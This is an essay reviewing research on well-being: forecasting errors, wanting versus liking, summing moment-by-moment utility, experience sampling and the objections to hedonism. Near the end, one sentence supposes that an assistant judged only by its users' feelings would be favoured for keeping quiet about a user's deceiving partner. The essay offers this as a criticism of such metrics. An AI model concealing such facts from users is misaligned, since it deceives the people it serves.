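Larger events have received more attention, mainly from the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert. Their *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how intense it will be and how long it will last. People rarely get the first part wrong, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports no notable errors there to discuss. Their mistakes concern intensity and duration. In Gilbert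 and Wilson's studies, people overestimated how much the end of a relationship, a decision about tenure or the victory of a favoured politician would affect them. Researchers call this tendency the *impact bias*.

One cause is that people think about the event and forget what else will be going on. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would change their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. The error shrank but did not disappear when researchers first had fans write down how they would spend the days after the game. People also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge a lasting state by the moment of entering it. For instance, when asked about life as a paraplegic, they imagine the tragedy of becoming one.

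Some of the apparent error may come from the way researchers ask the question. In a typical study, people imagine that an event has happened and predict how happy they will be "in general" some days later. After the event, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people interpret the first question as "How will you feel about the event?" but answer the second about their happiness in general.

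In one study, 394 students with a preference in the 2008 American presidential election predicted, three weeks before the vote, how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 and John McCain's about 3, whether the question was about their happiness in general or their happiness about the result. In the days after Obama's victory, students who reported their happiness in general showed the usual bias of overestimating how much an event will affect them. McCain's supporters in particular were much happier than they had predicted. But among students who reported how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

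Predictions correlated with later feelings at .89 when the later question mentioned the election and at .30 when it did not. The first figure probably overstates how accurately the students predicted their feelings, because it pools both sides and it is easy to predict that winners will be happier than losers. The comparison of averages is better evidence. In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had understood the prediction question. Of those who had predicted their happiness "in general", at least three-quarters said they took it to mean their happiness about the election. In a third study, about exam grades, clarifying the question made predictions less extreme. For a better grade than expected, the average prediction fell from 8.4 to 7.4.

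Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated the intensity of their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked them, after a delay, how they felt in general. The overestimate was 0.37 when researchers asked about the event after a delay, and about zero when they asked about it immediately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis had omitted contrary studies, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results and included conditions designed to reduce the bias. They calculated that the bias was still 0.53 for delayed questions about the event, and at least 0.35 for immediate ones.

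Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended their coding in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* and pointed out that the bias remained largest for delayed, general questions even without the studies designed to reduce it. They had coded the spring-break study, one of the disputed cases, as showing no bias. Wilson and Gilbert seem to have the better argument about that study, because the students predicted stronger feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant, than they later reported. Wirtz and colleagues themselves describe this as overestimating intensity.

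A new experiment in the 2013 reply is more informative than the argument over coding. One group read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article itself. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, not significantly different from the forecast. Those who first answered two questions about how well written and engaging the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The forecast was roughly right about how people felt on finishing the article but badly wrong about how they felt two minutes later.

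People seem to predict fairly well how they will feel while they are paying attention to something, but to overestimate how much it will affect them the rest of the time. Their predictions are good enough for choosing a concert or anticipating a dentist's appointment, but less reliable for choosing a house or a job, because people mostly live with these while thinking about something else.

People can overestimate how much they will enjoy something and still choose well. If someone exaggerates the pleasure of a beach holiday and a walking holiday by the same amount, they will still pick the one they would enjoy more. The exaggeration does harm when it is greater for one option than for the other, or when the person weighs the expected pleasure against something they judge more accurately, such as the price. Most forecasting studies compare predicted feelings with actual ones but don't track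 decisions, so they show that people mispredict their feelings but not how often this leads to bad choices.

### Wanting without liking

A person who remembers or predicts wrongly still chooses what they think they will enjoy. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has studied another possibility, that the drive to get something can grow without any increase in the pleasure of having it. He puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he means brain processes that can operate without conscious desire or conscious pleasure.

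To study them separately, he needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal worked for something, so he used facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. Experimenters can run a solution straight into a rat's mouth, film its face and count these movements. The rat doesn't have to work for the taste, so its effort doesn't affect the count.

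Many researchers in the 1980s thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But their faces still showed the normal signs of enjoyment when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths. Apparently the rats had lost the drive to get food but still enjoyed tasting it.

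Cindy Wyvell and Berridge produced the opposite effect in 2000. Their rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and separately learned that a signal meant sugar was coming whatever they did. The experimenters then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and counted lever presses with the signal on and off while no sugar was given. The drug greatly increased the burst of pressing that the signal set off, but in separate taste tests it did not make the rats show any more enjoyment of sugar.

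The rats' frenzied pressing came with the signal and faded when the signal stopped. If the drug had made the rats believe that sugar was now more delicious, they should have pressed harder throughout the session. Berridge therefore takes this as a case of irrational choice, which he defines strictly as decision utility exceeding remembered or predicted utility. The animal pursues something more than its memory or expectation of enjoying it would justify. By this definition, the cold-water students were not irrational, since they chose the trial they remembered as less bad, and someone who moves to a sunny city in the false belief that it will make them happy is not irrational either.

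Rats cannot report what they expect, so their predicted utility always has to be inferred. A later experiment, by Mike Robinson and Berridge in 2013, controlled the animals' memories more tightly. They taught rats that the appearance of a particular lever meant a squirt of intensely salty water, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before they had tasted salt in this state, so they wanted the salt even though all their memories of its taste were bad.

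This result also shows a weakness in the definition. Rats that are short of salt enjoy it when they get it, so their wanting was a better guide than their memory. Decision utility that exceeds remembered utility is a sign that something other than memory is driving the choice, which can sometimes benefit the chooser. The mistake is to pursue something that then fails to please. In an extreme case reported in 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever rats encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod.

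The best evidence in humans comes from addiction and medicine. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to reminders of the drug, so that craving grows even as the pleasure stays the same or declines. Some people with Parkinson's disease, who take medicines that act on dopamine, begin to gamble or shop compulsively or take far more of their medicine than they need. In 2006 Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned patients who overused their medicine and found that the amount of dopamine it released was related to how much they wanted the medicine but not to how much they liked it.

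It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary choices. In 2015, Eva Pool and colleagues adapted the lever experiment for people, replacing the lever with a handgrip and the sugar with the smell of chocolate. Participants who had just done a stressful task squeezed harder when they saw a picture associated with the smell, but did not rate the smell as more pleasant. In 2010, Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv found that people who had failed to win a prize would pay more for it than people who had won it, but were more likely to trade it away once they had it. Researchers have also looked for this gap between wanting and liking in people who use a relationship-seeking AI.

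These experiments make it plausible that healthy people sometimes want things out of proportion to how much they enjoy them, especially when they are stressed, frustrated or faced with a reminder. They don't show that this is common. People usually want roughly what they like, and the experimenters had to arrange special conditions to separate the two. Behaviour alone is also a poor test of whether someone wants a thing more than they enjoy it. A viewing log would look the same whether a person watched one more video at eleven o'clock because of a cue-driven urge, because they were too tired to get up, or because they expected the next clip to be better than the last.

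### Choices that aim at something else

Taken literally, Berridge's definition would also count many sensible choices as irrational. A person who phones a dying friend expects an hour of sadness, so the decision utility of the call is well above its predicted pleasure. The definition works for a rat pressing a lever for sugar because pleasure is the only thing at stake. People have other aims, and in surveys some choose the option they expect to make them less happy.

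Memory can be one of those aims. A mountaineer may accept cold, fear and exhaustion for the sake of having reached the summit, and researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cover Story* suggest that people may go on holiday partly to look forward to it and look back on it. A person who chooses for these reasons is making a trade. But the cold-water students, so far as anyone could tell, took their nicer memory as evidence that the trial had hurt less, rather than knowingly accepting half a minute of discomfort for the sake of that memory.

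People can still misjudge such a trade. *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports that people systematically overestimate how much they will look back on their experiences. They still want to remember, but the experience comes to mind less often as time passes. Someone who endures a miserable trek for the memories may therefore get less from them than they expected, even if every memory is good.

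People who choose what they enjoy less may be making an error, or they may want something other than enjoyment. One way to tell is to ask whether they would still make the same choice after the suspected error was corrected. The people who saw the two pain profiles together chose the shorter one, which suggests that the cold-water students would have done the same if they had seen both records. Someone who buys a house for the view might reconsider on learning how rarely the owners look at it, and a craving may pass once the reminder is out of sight. A person phoning a dying friend has an aim other than enjoyment, and would still call even with a perfect forecast of how every minute would feel.

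## Can moments of experience be measured and added up?

Researchers can measure moments of experience well enough to describe how a group typically feels on a working day. They can't yet score one person's evening minute by minute without disrupting it. Whether to add up the measurements depends on a few assumptions about how the parts of an episode contribute to the whole.

The long cold-water trial was worse than the short one under any sensible rule for adding up moments, but most comparisons are harder. Ten minutes of laughter followed by an hour of mild boredom may be better or worse than a quiet evening with a book. To rank them, somebody has to decide how to weigh intensity against duration.

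### From three axioms to a sum

Kahneman and colleagues begin with a utility profile, a record that gives each moment of an episode a number: positive if it feels pleasant, negative if it feels unpleasant, zero if neither. Apart from the zero, the numbers need only be ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2. They then set three conditions, or axioms, for ranking profiles by total utility:

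1. Adding a neutral period to a profile does not change its total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any point never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility makes the whole better.

The rules that seem to describe memory break these axioms, even though the axioms look almost too obvious to dispute. A single minute of pain at 8 has a peak-end score of 8 and an average of 8. Adding a minute in which the patient feels neither good nor bad lowers both scores to 4, although Axiom 1 requires them to stay the same.

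Axioms 1 and 2 are enough to prove temporal monotonicity, the principle that the cold-water students violated. Adding a neutral minute to an episode does not change its total utility, and making that minute painful cannot raise the total, so adding a painful minute cannot improve the episode.

All three axioms together lead to the main result, Theorem 1. Let u(t) be instant utility at time t, in an episode that lasts from 0 to T. Given some technical conditions, the axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

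∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never decreases and v(0) = 0. In words, convert every rating into a value, multiply each value by the time spent at it, and add up the results. The conversion is necessary because the ratings are only ordinal, and an observer can work it out from trade-offs between intensity and time. In an example that Mitrouchev gives, someone judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3. That person should give −5 twice the value of −3.

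The rule is a sum because of Axiom 3. An example is an evening with three equal parts, each with a constant rating. If two such evenings have the same last part, then by Axiom 3 the one with the better beginning is better overall, however good or bad the shared ending is. The same holds for a shared beginning. A 1968 result by the economist W. M. Gorman extends this to any shared part, and implies that the ranking must come from adding three separate scores, one for each part. A rule that gave a bonus to evenings that end better than they began would violate Axiom 3, because the value of a good ending would then depend on the beginning.

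Axiom 1 ensures that all three parts use the same scoring scale, because a part at 6 is worth the same whether it stands alone, comes before two neutral parts, or comes after them. Repeating the argument with shorter and shorter parts turns the sum into an integral.

A fourth axiom removes the need for v. It requires that if two profiles both go up by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same. Kahneman and colleagues prove that Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the plain integral of instant utility. This simplifies the arithmetic but requires much more of the ratings, because a one-point improvement must now count equally from 2 to 3 and from 6 to 7. The observer in Mitrouchev's example could not accept this axiom for the ratings as they stand, because adding them up ranks two minutes at −3 (a total of −6) as worse than one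 minute at −5 (a total of −5).

### What the sum counts and ignores

The table gives two totals for each of three invented evenings. The first uses the ratings as given. The second uses a v that doubles the weight of unpleasant moments, so −2 counts as −4.

| Evening | Total, ratings at face value | Total, bad moments doubled | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min at +4, 60 at +1, 30 at −2 | 120 + 60 − 60 = 120 | 60 | 1 |
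| The same in reverse order | 120 | 60 | 4 |
| 30 min at +4, 60 at +1, 90 at −2 | 120 + 60 − 180 = 0 | −180 | 1 |

Reversing the order of the evening changes neither total, but adding an hour of mild unpleasantness changes them a lot. The peak-end average, by contrast, improves when the order is reversed and is unaffected by the extra hour. In general, the theory requires only the time a person spent at each level of feeling. The choice of v also matters because it determines whether the longest evening counts as breaking even or as distinctly bad.

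Because duration counts, an episode with ten minutes of pleasure and an hour of discomfort is good overall only if the pleasure is, on average, more than six times as intense as the discomfort, after both are converted by v. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that people who don't regret an addiction may remember how intense the pleasure was but neglect how long the milder misery lasted.

### Do feelings add up when events do not?

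Axiom 3 is false when applied to events. Kahneman and colleagues point out that whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They apply the axiom to feelings instead. After a morning of tennis, tired legs make the walk less pleasant at the time, so the afternoon's ratings already include the effect of the morning, and counting it again would be a mistake.

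Mitrouchev objects that the order of events can change the total. If John plays football and then drinks beer, he rates the match at 6 and the beer at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer at 5 and the match at −3, because he is running with a full stomach, for a total of 2. But the axiom is about the same feelings in a different order, and John's feelings differ between the two cases, so the example does not refute it. It is still a good warning for anyone who records events and infers the feelings from them. Mitrouchev suggests that order stops mattering only when two episodes are far enough apart not to affect each other, which seems right for a log of events.

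Kahneman proposed a cleaner test, which Mitrouchev also discusses. A man unexpectedly wins $500, then $10,000, and suddenly dies. This order is better for him than the reverse, because $500 is hardly exciting after $10,000. But if we know only that he had two pleasures of different intensity just before he died, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev wonders what the death adds to the argument. Presumably it rules out after-effects, since a winner who lived would remember the day, and his memories might depend on the order.

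Many people would still rather have a week that gets better than one that gets worse. Suppose one person rates three successive days 2, 4, 6 and another rates them 6, 4, 2. Part of the appeal of the rising sequence is the hope along the way and the satisfaction of arriving, but these are feelings, so the ratings already include them. Anyone who still prefers the rising sequence must think that improvement is good in itself, even when it brings no additional pleasure. Theorem 1 can't refute this view, because a person who holds it will reject Axiom 3. The view has little appeal when applied to a visit to the dentist, but more when applied to a career or a marriage.

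The theory also gives an experience the same weight whenever it happens. Economists often allow people to discount the future, because people make decisions at a particular time, from which tomorrow looks closer than next year. Kahneman and colleagues reply that total utility is not evaluated from any particular time, so an hour of pain should count the same whenever it occurs. This matters most for habits with immediate benefits and long-term harms. Mitrouchev imagines a man who gives more weight to his evenings, when he plays with his cat, than to his mornings, when he has to get up for work. But this man cares about the cat, and would presumably value their play just as much in the morning.

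Mitrouchev himself gives the strongest case for neutrality about time, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday, and would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit considered this choice irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain.

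### Where is zero?

Axiom 1 requires a neutral point that stays the same. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to temperature. If someone puts their hands in two pails of warm water, one pail warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the water temperatures differ.

Mitrouchev doubts that the neutral point stays fixed as a person's life changes. In his example, a woman becomes rich enough to afford caviar and rates tuna as less pleasant than she used to. If she now enjoys tuna less, her lower rating is correct and the theory has no problem. But she might enjoy it as much as ever and have a higher standard for calling something pleasant. Her old and new ratings would then have different neutral points, and nobody could tell this from the ratings alone.

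A small change in which rating counts as neutral can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the viewer who watched videos until half past eleven rates the first 30 minutes at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other two hours at 4.5. If 4 is neutral, the first 30 minutes are worth 30 × 3 = 90 and the other two hours add 120 × 0.5 = 60, so it was worth continuing to watch. If 5 is neutral, the first 30 minutes are worth 30 × 2 = 60 and the other two hours subtract 120 × 0.5 = 60, leaving a total of zero.

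The location of zero matters here because the two options differ in length. But the viewer would have spent those two hours doing something else. If both options cover the whole evening and the ratings are added without adjustment, moving the zero changes both totals equally and doesn't change their ranking. A designer who can't locate zero could therefore ask whether the extra videos felt better than what the viewer would have done instead, although this is hard to find out because the alternative never happened.

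### What belongs to the episode?

In 2024 the behavioural scientist Daniel Read examined what has to be true before anyone can use an episode's total utility to say that a person chose badly. Two of his conditions concern measurement. The first, which he calls *comprehensiveness*, is that the measure has to capture everything the person feels at that moment. Someone asked at a party how happy they are may describe how much they are enjoying the party and leave out their worry about a medical test. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

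The other condition, *personal independence*, is that the episode could be inserted into a life without changing any other part of it. Parties don't meet this condition, because people look forward to them and remember them. Read could not think of any episode that meets it, and he specifically rules out painful colonoscopies. Extending the episode to include its effects helps, but some effects will always fall outside it unless it covers the person's whole life. He provisionally concludes that there may be few or no cases in which total utility can show which episode was better.

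This condition seems too strict for comparisons between two options. If someone will sleep equally well after either of two films, the effect on their sleep cancels out, even though neither film is independent of the rest of their life. The condition matters when the options have different after-effects. A longer colonoscopy with a gentler ending might make a patient more willing to come back, and an evening of videos reduces sleep. A fair total for that evening would have to include at least the next day.

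### Asking at random moments

Edgeworth wanted a machine that recorded pleasure continuously. In *experience sampling*, researchers sample moments instead. They usually give people an electronic device for a period such as a week, according to the National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013), and it prompts them at various times of day to fill in a short survey about how they feel. If the prompts come at random, the average answer estimates average instant utility, and multiplying it by the number of waking hours gives an estimate of the total.

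The method works better for weeks than for single episodes. With five random prompts in a 15-hour day, the chance that at least one falls within a particular 20-minute episode is about 11%.

Experience sampling largely avoids errors of memory, but it relies on people answering the same way throughout the study. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collect reasons to doubt that they do. Among 706 adults who answered up to 42 prompts in a week, response times fell by 32%. Practice could explain that, but in another week-long study the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8%. In a study of adolescents, reported time on social media became less closely related to objective measurements as the study went on.

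The meaning of a rating can also change over time. After childbirth, for example, a woman may give a lower number to a pain she would once have rated as severe. People also tend to report stronger negative feelings at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason. A company that surveyed new users for a month could mistake this decline for a benefit of its product. Stone and colleagues don't claim these problems occur in every study. But there is usually no objective measure of feelings that could separate a real change from a change in reporting.

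Answering repeated prompts is a considerable burden. In a two-week study with five prompts a day, participants answered about 70% of them, although they could earn up to $150 (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026, *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*). The missing moments probably aren't typical, since people are unlikely to pick up a phone while swimming or arguing.

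Asking people about an experience could also change it. In the experiments with film clips, cold water and colonoscopies, reporting feelings at the time made little or no difference to people's later judgements. A randomised trial in *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life* (2025) prompted recently bereaved people about their grief five times a day for two weeks, and found no effect on symptoms for the group as a whole. These findings are reassuring about lasting harm, but a prompt could still spoil the moment it interrupts without affecting a later judgement or a symptom score. Stone and colleagues found very few studies of how the effects of repeated asking develop over time. Some health programmes ask people to monitor their physical activity in order to change it.

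### Reconstructing yesterday

*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the *day reconstruction method* to avoid interrupting people. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they record what they were doing, where and with whom, and rate twelve feelings from 0 to 6. The researchers tried the method on 1,018 employed women and analysed the responses of the 909 who had worked on the day they described. The women listed an average of 14 episodes, lasting about an hour each.

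These ratings are still memories, and a peak or an ending could distort the rating of any single episode. But the women were recalling an hour from the day before, and the diary records how long each episode lasted, which people neglect when they judge a whole experience. Kahneman and his co-authors had proposed a similar method in 1997, asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

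People's reports of specific episodes can differ greatly from their general beliefs about what they enjoy. In earlier surveys, parents put time with their children at the top of the list of enjoyable activities. When participants reconstructed their days, taking care of children ranked only just above computer use, housework, work and commuting for positive feelings. The researchers attribute this to the difference between believing "I enjoy my kids" and recalling how the kids behaved last night.

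The total also depends on how long each activity lasts. The women rated positive feelings at 5.10 during intimate relations and 3.62 at work, but they spent an average of 0.2 hours a day on intimate relations and 6.9 at work. Multiplying ratings by hours gives about 1 for intimate relations and 25 for work. To get total utility, somebody would also have to account for negative feelings and decide how much positive feeling they cancel.

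That decision comes up often, because the women reported some positive feeling for 97% of the time and some negative feeling for 66%, so for at least 63% of the time they were in episodes that contained both. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) accepts that "good" and "bad" seem to come from separate systems that can be active together, but argues that a single value for each moment is still useful. That may be true, but a sum of such values will give a tense, exciting hour the same score as a dull one if the good and bad feelings in each hour balance.

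The method agrees fairly well with experience sampling, which the method's inventors treat as the gold standard. Both show tiredness falling during the morning and rising later in the day, a pattern people are unlikely to invent, since most would expect tiredness to increase steadily. That comparison involved different groups of people, but *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* describes a more direct one, in which Dockray and colleagues used both methods with the same 94 working women. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlations between methods ranged from .58 to .90. These correlations mainly show that the two methods rank people similarly, so they are weaker evidence that the methods agree about individual hours.

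The women took 45 to 75 minutes to reconstruct a day in full. A shorter version has made large surveys practical. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* (2013) covers interviews with 47,222 adults in seven countries and reports adequate reliability and validity. But few people would do even the short version every night for a video app.

### Reading feelings from phones and watches

If sensors could measure feelings, people would not need to report them. Zhu and colleagues had 133 people's phones record their location, calls and screen use while the people reported their feelings on a seven-point scale. The researchers then tried to predict each person's last four reports. As a benchmark, they guessed the person's earlier average, which missed by 0.66 points for negative feelings and 0.71 for positive ones. A model that used the phone data as well as earlier reports missed by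 0.62 and 0.70. The improvement was tiny for negative feelings and not statistically significant for positive ones.

The benchmark matters because some people are nearly always more cheerful than others, so a model can appear accurate just by learning to tell people apart. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (2026) calls the evidence on passive prediction "sparse and mixed" and criticises two earlier studies for omitting this comparison. One of them found an average correlation of about .59 between predicted and reported moods, but did not show how well a person's usual mood would have predicted the same reports.

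Predicting the feelings of strangers is harder still. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained models on phone and watch data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. For sadness, the best model scored 0.573 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one moment when somebody reported at least slight sadness and another when somebody reported none, the model would pick out the sad moment about 57% of the time. The score rose to 0.71 when the test included only people's most extreme answers. For happiness it was 0.508, no better than guessing.

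Both teams trained their models to predict self-reports, so even a perfect model would reproduce any carelessness or drift in the answers. The phones in Zhu and colleagues' study recorded when the screen was on, but not what was on it. A video app records much more about what its users watch, so it might be better at distinguishing amusement from boredom. To find out, its developers would first have to ask some viewers how they felt.

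## Is the quality of experience the right standard of benefit?

The quality of experience is a good standard of benefit for things people do for the sake of how they feel. For most other things it is relevant but incomplete. *Hedonism* holds that only the quality of someone's experience makes their life better or worse for them. Bentham believed this, and philosophers such as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer still defend it. A weaker view is that experience always matters but may not be all that matters. Most of the objections below apply to hedonism but not to the weaker view.

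Kahneman wrote in support of both answers. The philosopher Alexandrova collects his statements in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (2005). In 1999 he wrote that policy should aim to raise measures of objective well-being rather than measures of satisfaction. A year later he called objective happiness a significant constituent of a good life, but not the only one. In the *Preface* to the 1999 book that contained the first statement, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz had already denied that the quality of life comes down to the balance of pleasure and pain. Kahneman later abandoned the moment-based standard.

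### The case for counting moments

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of their instant utility, which ranks periods of equal length the same way the total does. For example, he thinks it makes sense to call a woman named Helen happy in March if she spent most of the month doing things she would rather have continued than stopped, and little of it in situations she wanted to escape. The measure is "objective" only in the sense that somebody calculates it from a record of Helen's own reports instead of asking her in April how happy she was in March.

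The main argument for judging benefit by the quality of experience is that Helen lived through every moment. If she had toothache for two weeks and remembers only the worst day, forgetting the other thirteen doesn't mean they hurt any less. The standard also counts duration, which people agree is important once they think about it.

Measuring experience also avoids relying on forecasts. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, consider judging public policies by measured experience because people make systematic errors when they predict it. People underestimate how far they will adapt to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (the *focusing illusion*). These errors can affect real decisions. In Britain, according to Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience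 utility*, decisions about paying for new drugs draw on surveys that ask the general public how much time or money they would give up to be rid of a medical condition. Many respondents must be imagining a condition they have never had, whereas patients could report how their days actually go.

Measuring experience also has an advantage when people's preferences change. An addict who takes a drug and a non-addict who doesn't may both be getting what they prefer, but Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a measure of experience could still show that the addict is worse off. The same reasoning would apply to a video app that gradually made its viewers want more videos. Viewers who then watched more would be satisfying their new preference, but a record of their feelings could show whether the change had done them any good.

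The record also gives no special weight to the present, which is useful when judging anything that people enjoy now and pay for later.

In his most cautious argument, Kahneman compares two lives that are equally meaningful and satisfying, one cheerful and the other sad and tense. Almost anyone would say the cheerful life is better, which shows that experience counts. But the comparison doesn't settle how much experience should count when the sadder life is also more meaningful, and people disagree about that case.

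### The machine and the deceived partner

The best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, so convincingly that you would not know you were attached to it. If only experience mattered, you would have no reason to refuse a life in the machine that felt better than your own. Many people would refuse anyway. Nozick concluded that other things matter to us, such as actually doing things and not just seeming to do them.

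A hedonist can reply that the refusals come from *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Reversing the offer tests this. In the reversed version, someone tells you that your whole life so far has taken place in the machine and offers to disconnect you, so that you can begin a real life you know nothing about. A person who cared above all about reality would accept. If you hesitate, you are probably attached to the life you know, and the same attachment may explain why you refused to enter the machine.

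Some evidence suggests that people's own circumstances affect their answers to such questions. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. Status quo bias could explain this, but people who care more about their health may also have done more to become healthy.

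The reply weakens Nozick's evidence but doesn't establish hedonism. Someone might stay in the machine because they love the family they know there, and still care whether that family is real.

Alexandrova takes an example from the philosopher L. W. Sumner that makes a similar point without the machine. A woman lives happily with a partner who hides that he is using her for his own ends, and she later finds out. Nobody had asked her to give up a familiar life for a strange one, so status quo bias has no obvious role. Alexandrova thinks intuitions divide over whether this was a good time in the woman's life, and that the woman could reasonably conclude she had been happy but not doing well, both happy and doing well, or neither.

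A hedonist would say that those years were good for her and that the discovery was bad because it was painful. But this implies that the deception would not have harmed her if she had never found out, which few people would accept about a friend. If an assistant knew about the partner, a designer who judged it only by how its users felt would often have reason to prefer that it kept quiet.

### Lives of struggle

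Daniel Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, at least as legend portrays him, who struggled all his life to master painting and received no reward for it. A record of his feelings might well look worse than an unremarkable but happy person's, but Read suggests that van Gogh might still have preferred his own life.

We are glad to have van Gogh's paintings, so we can easily confuse what his life gave us with what it gave him. The legend may also leave out many hours of absorption at the easel, and counting them would make his experience look better overall. These are reasonable doubts, and we can't ask him about them.

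A case that Loewenstein and Ubel cite is harder to explain away. Sigmund Freud, in severe pain from illness, refused any medicine stronger than aspirin and said, "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly." He was already in pain when he made this choice, so he was not underestimating it. He also described thinking in this state as torment, which counts against the explanation that thinking clearly gave him enough pleasure to outweigh the pain.

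To test a related idea, Loewenstein and other colleagues asked participants to compare patients who would each spend their last month in intensive care. One patient had a bad month in four respects: pain, control over daily surroundings, participation in treatment decisions and support for the family. The other patients did better in one of these respects or in all four. Participants shortened each better-off patient's life until it seemed as good overall as the first patient's. Three-quarters of them gave up some healthy life for a better last month in at least one comparison. The median amount given up was between 7.2 and 7.7 months for a single improvement and 8.3 months for all four.

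If the value of a life is the sum of its moments, giving up seven healthy months for one better month makes sense only if each day of that month improves by about seven times the value of a healthy day. Relief from terrible pain might be worth that much. Taking part in treatment decisions is less likely to be, yet people gave up about as much for each improvement on its own. Loewenstein and Ubel take this as evidence that people care about features of a life that a sum of moments leaves out.

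There is also reason to be cautious about these results, because the median for all four improvements together was only 0.6 to 1.1 months higher than for a single one. Respondents may have been expressing a general wish for a good death without weighing carefully what each improvement was worth.

### People who feel well in bad conditions

Loewenstein and Ubel's main objection concerns *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency of feelings to return towards their usual level after circumstances change. People with paraplegia or kidney failure report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect. In one study, handheld computers prompted dialysis patients and healthy people to report their moods at random times for a week, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly.

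Patients nevertheless want very much to be well. Loewenstein and Ubel's team asked people with a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag, to imagine they had 120 months to live. The team asked how many of those months they would give up to have normal bowel function for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%. Yet the patients' moods were similar to those of people without a colostomy. If mood were all that mattered to them, they should have been willing to give up very little.

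Loewenstein and Ubel checked in several ways whether patients felt worse than they reported. In one, they telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic, and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction, so patients did not seem to be exaggerating their satisfaction for a health study.

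Patients might also use the rating scale differently. Someone who has been very ill may call a day "good" when a healthy person would call it mediocre. Kahneman calls this kind of process a *satisfaction treadmill*, in which people's standards for declaring themselves satisfied change. To check for this, Loewenstein and Ubel's team had people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients used the scale much as the other participants did. They also ranked their own illness as less serious relative to the other items, which a change in how they used the numbers could not explain.

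A hedonist could instead accept the reported moods and question the trade-offs. Asking how much someone would give up to be rid of a colostomy makes them think about the colostomy, which they may not do for most of the day. The answer of 18 months could therefore be partly due to the focusing illusion.

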